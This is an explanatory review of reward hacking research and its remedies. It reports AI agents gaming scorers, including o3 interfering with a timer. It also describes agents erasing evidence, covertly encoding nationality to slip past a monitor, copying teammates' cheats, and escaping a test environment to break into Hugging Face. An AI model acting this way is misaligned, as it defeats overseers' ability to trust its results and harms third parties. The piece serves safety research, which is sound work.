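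A model may cheat because it is under too much optimization pressure, or because the task is so badly specified that cheating is the easiest or only way to pass, even under light pressure. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the task fixed, increasing the pressure and measuring the true reward at each stage. This is fairly easy in a small simulated world but very hard in a commercial product.

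### Old safety tests for new agents

The AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) are small games in which an agent moves around a grid. Çağatan and Zhao rebuilt nine of them for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model reads the grid as text and replies with a move. In five of the games, the agent's points are a proxy for the true reward, which is a hidden score.

In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, but GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points in proxy reward and 3.4 in true reward.

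These models had no practice at the games, and their instructions didn't mention the goal, the points or any dangers, so it is hard to say how much of their behavior was reward hacking and how much was guesswork. In a game about not resisting an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a top score only because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct did badly on both the proxy (−19.9) and the true reward (−9.1), which looks more like confusion than reward hacking.

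When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its true reward rose to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 48.4 without that instruction, and they conclude that vague instructions are not the main problem. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and a difference in skill could account for the rest.

They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximize the proxy. These are approximate averages for the two largest models:

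| Game | Parameters | Proxy reward before and after | True reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50, then 25 | −56, then 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63, then 40 | −63, then 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24, then 22 | −23, then 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35, then 22 | −29, then 0 |

One of the three runs in the top row stalled, and the row's results after training leave it out. The researchers also stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs before they had fully settled.

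In Çağatan and Zhao's results, the true reward rose by more than 20 points in every row, probably because models that could barely play had learned how to, although they write that reinforcement learning failed to improve the true reward and could even reduce it. The two rewards started close together, and the proxy finished 15 to 22 points ahead. The true reward therefore rose more slowly than the proxy, which is milder than overoptimization.

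In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut that the designers never want it to use, but it loses points for doing so only when a supervisor is present. The trained models took the shortcut early, scored well and kept taking it. Crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer history and adding randomness all failed to change this. More training on the same proxy would probably not help either, because the shortcut earns more whenever the supervisor is away.

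The proxy reward in Boat Race is nearly the same for good and bad behaviour. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 points by completing laps, and the trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth. The problem in both games is therefore the reward specification, and training mainly made the models more efficient at exploiting it.

Island Navigation, another game, shows that an agent can go wrong even with a correct reward. The agent has to reach a goal without walking into water, and the proxy reward is the same as the true reward. The smaller models learned to head for the water. An agent loses a point with each step and drowning ends the game, so these models lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering around without finding the goal. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal. Training had settled on a poor solution in the smaller models, but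 someone who saw only the drowning agents might blame the reward.

### Models that recognize their own cheating

Language models sometimes exploit flaws in how a task is scored even when they can recognize that the user doesn't want this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. Its solution looked up the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated, returned that answer and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

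o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another. METR suspected that the difference arose because agents could read the scoring code in the tasks with the higher rate. The same model produced both figures, so its training can't explain the difference between them, whereas a difference in opportunity can. Training might still explain why o3 took the opportunity. To find out, METR would have had to compare versions of o3 with more and less reinforcement learning.

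Clear instructions don't always prevent cheating. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study from May 2026 in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. In another test, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. These single cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

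### How often models cheat on impossible tasks

One way to get a rate is to give a model a task that it cannot complete honestly and count how often it appears to succeed. Anthropic used two tests of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), gives these rates:

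| Test | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in every row, with the widest margin in the bottom row. In the graphical tasks, the instruction not to hack seems to have backfired with Opus 4.6 but worked well with Mythos Preview. The improvement on coding problems without a warning is less certain. All the coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per rate. If so, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is only three attempts.

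Rates like these are much higher than one should expect in everyday use, where most tasks have an honest solution. The tests are deliberately misspecified, and they measure what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Comparing the two models reveals little about optimization pressure because Anthropic changed many things between them, but it does show that a newer model doesn't necessarily cheat more.

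A model might also behave better in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", where a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified which tests it had constructed after training. Success on a test that resembles a model's training is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

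### Cheating that spreads among agents

Most tests of reward hacking involve one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. In the main version of the task, agents had to solve a programming problem for which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

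Most of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of them cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round of working in teams, before seeing any of their teammates' code. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The sentence explained how the scoring worked but didn't permit cheating. When given this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record of past work and weren't given the sentence.

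After each round, agents could read what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Accepted cheats in view | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
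| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Opus 5.5 may be a real improvement, but the models' ranking seems to depend on the test.

Cheating spread among AI agents even when the cheats were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

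Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and many of them gave it as a reason in their written reasoning. Measurements inside the small open model Llama-3.1-8B provide some support. On a scale where 0 matched working alone and 1 matched explicit permission to cheat, the model's internal activity scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. This evidence is only tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

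Agents can also learn a working method from another agent's cheat. They copied many of the rejected cheats, which permission can't easily explain. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and none of the code was labelled. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

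Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 cheated after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so training during the experiments can't have caused the spread. The faulty test created the opportunity to cheat, and sharing work made it much easier to find. A team is like a larger search because only one member has to discover an exploit, so the total pressure on the faulty test grows even if no agent tries harder.

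### From one task to another

Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The higher rate seems to have depended mostly on the earlier conversation itself.

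A habit learned in training can last much longer, because it is stored in the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is about the broader misalignment that follows when a model learns to hack rewards in training. Vaid cites it and several other studies as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

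Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model practises shortcuts, it may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and look for whatever satisfies it. According to their survey, the model can then begin to hide its intentions or pretend to accept the aims of its training, and this behaviour can survive later safety training. The mechanism is plausible but harder to establish than the spread of bad behaviour to new tasks. A model could behave badly on a new task because it is studying the evaluator, or because training has made related bad behaviours more likely without any such strategy.

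If hacking spreads this way, a misspecified reward can do damage well beyond the tasks it scores. A model might still behave worse elsewhere even if its developer fixed a faulty coding test after training. The bad specification would be the original cause, and further training would reinforce what the model learned from it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and messages for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally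 impossible.

The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. So they looked for details of the scorer at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents' existing answers would probably have passed. The agents were optimizing for a proxy they imagined, which was stricter than the real one.

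Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, so not all of them were simply maximizing their own scores. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. This resembles the spread of cheating in Vaid's teams, though these agents were more capable and went much further.

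OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains evidence for both a bad specification and too much pressure as causes of the agents' cheating on a test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, but the difference strongly suggests that a lack of honest solutions pushed agents towards cheating.

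OpenAI let some agents reason for much longer than its public products do, and the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the message exchange. This is close to an ideal comparison, since the test stayed the same while the pressure increased. However, it doesn't show that longer reasoning changed what the agents were inclined to do, because extra time also gives the same tendency more chances to appear. An agent with a constant 2% chance of starting to cheat in each hour would start within 10 hours 18% of the time and within 50 hours 64% of the time. The extra time would still be dangerous, even though the agent's tendency to cheat hadn't changed.

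OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to reproduce a program that it was allowed to test but not read. It found a way to read the program, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. It took control of the machine, changed the timestamp and was also rewarded. The agent had no authorized way to succeed, so rewarding success could only train it to go beyond its instructions.

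OpenAI says the boundary is hard to draw during training because people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its account of training suggests another possible cause, because rewarding unintended methods can reinforce them. Since all of these factors were present together, it is impossible to tell from the agents' behavior alone how much each contributed, or whether the attack would have happened without one of them.

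The rising rates during training have the same weakness. As training continues, a model collects more rewards for cheating, but it also becomes more skilled and more persistent. Any of these changes could make it probe its environment more often. Separating their effects would require comparing copies of the model that differed only in the rewards they received for cheating.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their instructions and surrounding software. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software from its products. Training may have made the behaviour possible, but the same model wouldn't necessarily behave this way for ordinary users. A model that behaves well in a product may still have the tendency.

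The agents' own explanations are useful but incomplete evidence. METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning and messages, but Vaid notes that written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the enormous volume of text. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents examine whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes.

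Comparing how often two deployed models are caught cheating can mislead. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of its tasks and a monitor catches half of the cases, so the developer counts 5%. Its successor cheats in 12% but hides it better, so the monitor catches only a third and the developer counts 4%. The newer model looks safer although it cheats more. The comparison is even less reliable if users give the newer model harder tasks or the developer has since repaired some faulty tests, because the two models then had different opportunities to cheat.

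## Which remedies hold up as optimization increases?

Developers can optimize less, improve the proxy, reward something different, or restrict what the model learns from the reward. Most experiments show only that a remedy works at the optimization pressure the researchers applied. A method that prevents reward hacking for 200 training steps may only delay it until step 300.

### KL penalties

With a KL penalty, engineers train the policy to maximize

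average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can keep improving the policy when the proxy's errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true value. The penalty sets how far the policy diverges, but whether that divergence is safe depends on the errors. Suppose the true value and the error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best policy then improves the true value by 1/β and diverges by 1/β² nats. With β = 1 it gains one standard deviation and diverges by 1 nat, and with β = 0.25 it gains four and diverges by 16.

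A KL penalty of any strength fails when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no divergence. A fixed cap on the divergence may not help either. Under a cap of 2 nats, better answers can add at most two standard deviations of true value, but an extreme error can add any amount of proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues think a policy under such a cap would probably give up nearly all its gains in quality to make its hacks more extreme. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

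A KL penalty seems to have much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that it let a policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a light KL penalty did not stop a 4-billion-parameter model from learning to hack in three environments, even though no prompt or extra reward encouraged it to.

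A stronger penalty would limit the damage from reward hacking, but it would also limit what the model can learn. The right strength is hard to choose, especially if nobody can tell when the model is hacking the reward.

Aouad and colleagues suggest basing the KL budget on the amount of preference data. In their model, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats. A smaller budget misses possible improvements, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Their best-of-n experiments stopped at 8.0 nats.

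### Stopping at the right time

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where more selection stops helping. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples around a chosen average. Engineers can then adjust the optimization pressure smoothly instead of one whole sample at a time.

The threshold is hard to find because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Engineers need a separate measurement of the true reward, such as expert ratings of a small sample. Without one, they have to stop optimizing early to be safe, as with Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, and lose some of the achievable true reward.

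Early stopping works by limiting optimization pressure, so it can't make higher pressure safe. A developer whose competitors keep training may find that limit hard to accept.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a more precise way to limit optimization pressure, which Jessica Taylor named quantilization. The designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as those a person might take. The system ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction q, instead of always choosing the highest.

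Suppose one plan in 10,000 from the trusted distribution is a disaster that costs 1,000, so that the average cost is 0.1. In the worst case, the proxy ranks all the disasters at the top:

| Fraction the system picks from | Highest possible chance of disaster | Highest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 10 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 1,000 |

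Picking at random from the top 1% of plans makes each plan at most 100 times as likely as before, so the average harm can rise at most 100-fold. Best-of-n makes a plan at score quantile u (from 0 to 1) n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, which is never more than n, so best-of-100 also raises the average harm at most 100-fold.

A KL limit protects against rare disasters much less than quantilization does, because it limits only the average log probability ratio across plans, while quantilization limits the increase in every plan's probability. A policy that raises the probability of disaster from 0.01% to 10%, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.60 nats. Quantilization that samples from the top half of the plans has a slightly larger divergence, 0.69 nats, but can raise the probability of disaster to no more than 0.02%.

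Quantilization's guarantee weakens in proportion to the optimization pressure. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also fails if the proxy can leave out unlimited benefits as well as costs. Suppose the proxy leaves out a benefit of 1 for 99% of the trusted plans and a cost of 99 for the 1% it ranks highest. These omissions average to zero over all the trusted plans, but a system that picks from the top 1% loses 99 points every time. If the omitted benefits have no limit, the possible loss is also unlimited, and only straightforward imitation keeps a guarantee.

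Repeated choices are another problem. A system that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by ten billion. Designers can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution of such plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using recordings of people playing. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent exploited the proxy and got less true reward than the quantilizers. Only the robot quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the recordings, while the car and pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse.

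A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% contains about 38 recordings for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball. That cutoff is also the highest optimization pressure Carey tried, equivalent to 4.6 nats. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Cautious and updated reward models

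Instead of limiting the pressure, engineers can try to give the optimizer fewer errors to find. One approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Strange | 1.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

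Averaging the three reward models' scores ranks the strange answer above the sound one, but ranking answers by their lowest score reverses that order. This pessimistic method works here because the models made different mistakes. All three models have learned to overrate padding, however, so the padded answer wins under either method.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic estimates reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and others state in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a policy trained on the most likely reward estimates can fail where one trained on pessimistic estimates succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers. Two methods mentioned earlier, cautious selection on school mathematics problems and discouraging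 behaviour the reward model had not seen, also kept performance rising where ordinary methods declined. However, a pessimistic system passes over good answers because they are unfamiliar.

Engineers can also update the proxy as the model's behaviour changes. Wolf and colleagues did this between rounds of training by collecting fresh comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) updates the proxy during a single training run. Periodically, a language model reads the policy's recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. A second model acts as a judge and applies the penalties to every answer.

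The researchers tested this method, Dynalize, on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained with the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually fell. The habits the reward model encouraged spread to most answers and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. With Dynalize, they could train for longer and got better results on the outside tests. Dynalize still helped after they retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, so its penalties did more than make up for an outdated reward model.

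This is probably the most practical way to improve a proxy under pressure, because it corrects the proxy in the regions the optimizer has reached. But it only catches habits that the first language model identifies as bad. If both this model and the reward model wrongly rate an answer as good, it will go unpenalized, and further training will favour such answers. Fixing each known fault may also leave others, as with the superhuman Go programs that kept losing to new variations of an old attack.

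### Judging the step instead of the outcome

Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets designers reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves. It also rewards methods the designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a compromise called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be without seeing its result. The agent can still make long-term plans, but only the kind whose usefulness the overseer can recognize.

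Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are valid but not that they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point. The program then earns 0.6 points if the tests are thorough and 1 point if they are trivial:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
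|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA gives it no reason to do so, even though the overseer never noticed the problem. But it also gives the agent no reason to write thorough tests, so the result depends on what the agent was already inclined to do.

The researchers ran a version of this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, training ten agents with each method. Ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the agents' own tests but worse programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

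In a second experiment, an agent summarized a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality, which predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Agents with ordinary training learned to signal the nationality covertly in their summaries. One described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalized these agents, but their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA agents did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

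The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the agents still used the hidden code. The monitor may therefore not have taught the agents to hide what they were doing. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned.

A third experiment varied how far ahead the agent was optimized. In a small grid world, the agent was meant to push one box into a hole, but it could earn more reward by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. Longer horizons made this hack more likely. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of horizons at which it did the task without hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result and began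 testing learned approval instead of handwritten approval.

MONA's protection depends on keeping approval separate from results. In the loan experiment, when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack came back. If an overseer observed the result of every plan and based the reward on it, MONA would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

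MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. The programming agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and any agent has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. More optimization pressure therefore shifts reward hacking into individual steps. The researchers recommend keeping steps small enough to judge accurately, but a more capable agent can do more damage in each step, so the steps would have to shrink as agents improve.

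MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably have discouraged that move. The researchers think current systems probably don't need MONA, and that developers should first improve their monitoring. They tested language models on tasks with only two steps, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on tasks with hundreds.

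### Restricting the direction of learning

A developer who can't find the flaw in a reward might still be able to restrict how the reward changes the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a training run that led to hacking with a clean one. For each run, they measured the similarity between the main direction of parameter change at step 20 and at step 80, where 1 means identical. The average was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers were below 0.1.

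Their remedy starts with a short period of supervised training on clean examples. For each matrix of parameters, they record the resulting change and split it into separate directions, ordered by size. They keep the K largest, which they call trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ holds their weights, which are proportional to their sizes and add up to 1. Suppose the only two trusted directions have sizes 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient has components of 4 and 4 in these directions and 10 in a third, untrusted direction, the update's components are 3, 1 and 0.

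Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a shortcut to the reward. They measured the true reward on problems without the shortcut:

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
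| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, as the model learned to rely on the shortcut. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward didn't reach that level within 400 steps, the longest run reported. With five or ten trusted directions, the model showed no hacking up to step 200. All the runs included a small KL penalty, which didn't prevent hacking in the ordinary run.

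The method did not visibly reduce capability here, since the highest true rewards were at least as good as with ordinary training. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the collapse. Stopping ordinary training at exactly the right moment would have kept a true reward of 0.505, not far below the best result of 0.541. The advantage of trusted directions is that they don't require knowing when to stop.

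The results at two passes may also make the versions with five and ten directions look better than they are. If the reported batch size counts answers, each step covers 256 problems and two passes take about 190 steps. These versions were free of hacking up to a slightly later point, so the table would not show any hacking that followed. More directions give the model more freedom to learn but also more ways to find the shortcut. The reward still favours the shortcut, so the method may only delay hacking.

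Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. It covers one model, one dataset and one kind of shortcut, and it has no comparison with ordinary training at a lower learning rate, which might also delay hacking. The method also needs clean examples, which are easy to get for school mathematics but harder to get for tasks that people can't do well themselves.

### Penalties, filters and permission to cheat

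If developers can detect hacking during training, they can penalize it directly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several ways of using this information in a small coding environment. All kept the hacking rate below 20%, but the model's performance on the real task varied between them.

The best result came from removing every example of hacking from the supervised training data before reinforcement learning began. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78. A fixed penalty for each detected hack also let the true reward recover and keep rising.

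Another method is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model to exploit the loophole during training but omit this instruction in deployment. This is meant to teach the model to hack when asked rather than in general. The method almost eliminated hacking in deployment, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.

Penalties for hacks work better if they start before hacks become common. Many training methods score several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that do better than the group's average. If 2 of 16 answers are hacks, a penalty lowers their scores relative to the other 14. If all 16 are hacks with the same reward and penalty, the penalty has no effect because it lowers the average by as much as it lowers each score.

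*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tries to detect hacking by looking for a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with shortcuts. It then uses that pattern to change how strongly training reinforces each answer. The paper compares this method with a penalty from an AI judge and with suppressing the pattern while the model writes. None of the three noticeably reduced coding ability in an environment without a loophole. This result is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model trained for longer would learn to hack without producing the pattern.

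The same concern applies to any detector used as a training signal. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the hacks that survive are the ones the monitor misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* examines giving flagged answers a negative reward and dropping them from training. Dropping them creates less incentive to evade the monitor, but hacks that the monitor misses earn the full reward either way.

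Some training changes are meant to stop reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour. According to the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked in Anthropic's 2025 study of this effect: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting may therefore be useful to a developer who can't remove every loophole. However, it doesn't stop the hacking itself, so more training could make the model better at finding exploits even if it uses them only when told to. The post's title also indicates that hacking doesn't always lead to severe misbehaviour elsewhere, and when it doesn't, these measures have less to prevent.

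### Choosing between stable answers on values

Most of these remedies depend on someone having already decided what the system should value. KL penalties and quantilizers keep a system close to its starting point. This helps if the starting point leads towards good values, but it preserves a bad starting point equally well. Trusted directions have the same limitation, because the clean examples determine which directions count as trusted.

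An ensemble can at least reveal that the training data leave a choice between objectives. In the earlier example of medicine reminders, objective A penalized reminders after the tenth and objective B didn't. An ensemble containing both would disagree about the twelfth reminder, and a pessimistic assistant would stop at ten. But because both objectives fit the training data, every model in the ensemble might have learned objective B. Reward models built from different language models are more likely to disagree about values, as Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma suggests. Even then, taking the lowest score gives each model a veto, which is itself a choice about values and doesn't settle which model is right.

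New preferences, such as patients' reactions to a twelfth reminder, can help more because they supply information that the old data lacked. MONA similarly has an overseer judge each step, and an overseer who sees that an action serves the wrong objective can withhold approval before the action has any consequences. Both remedies take their values from people's judgements, so they are only as good as those judgements, and they work only while the system's choices remain simple enough for people to understand.
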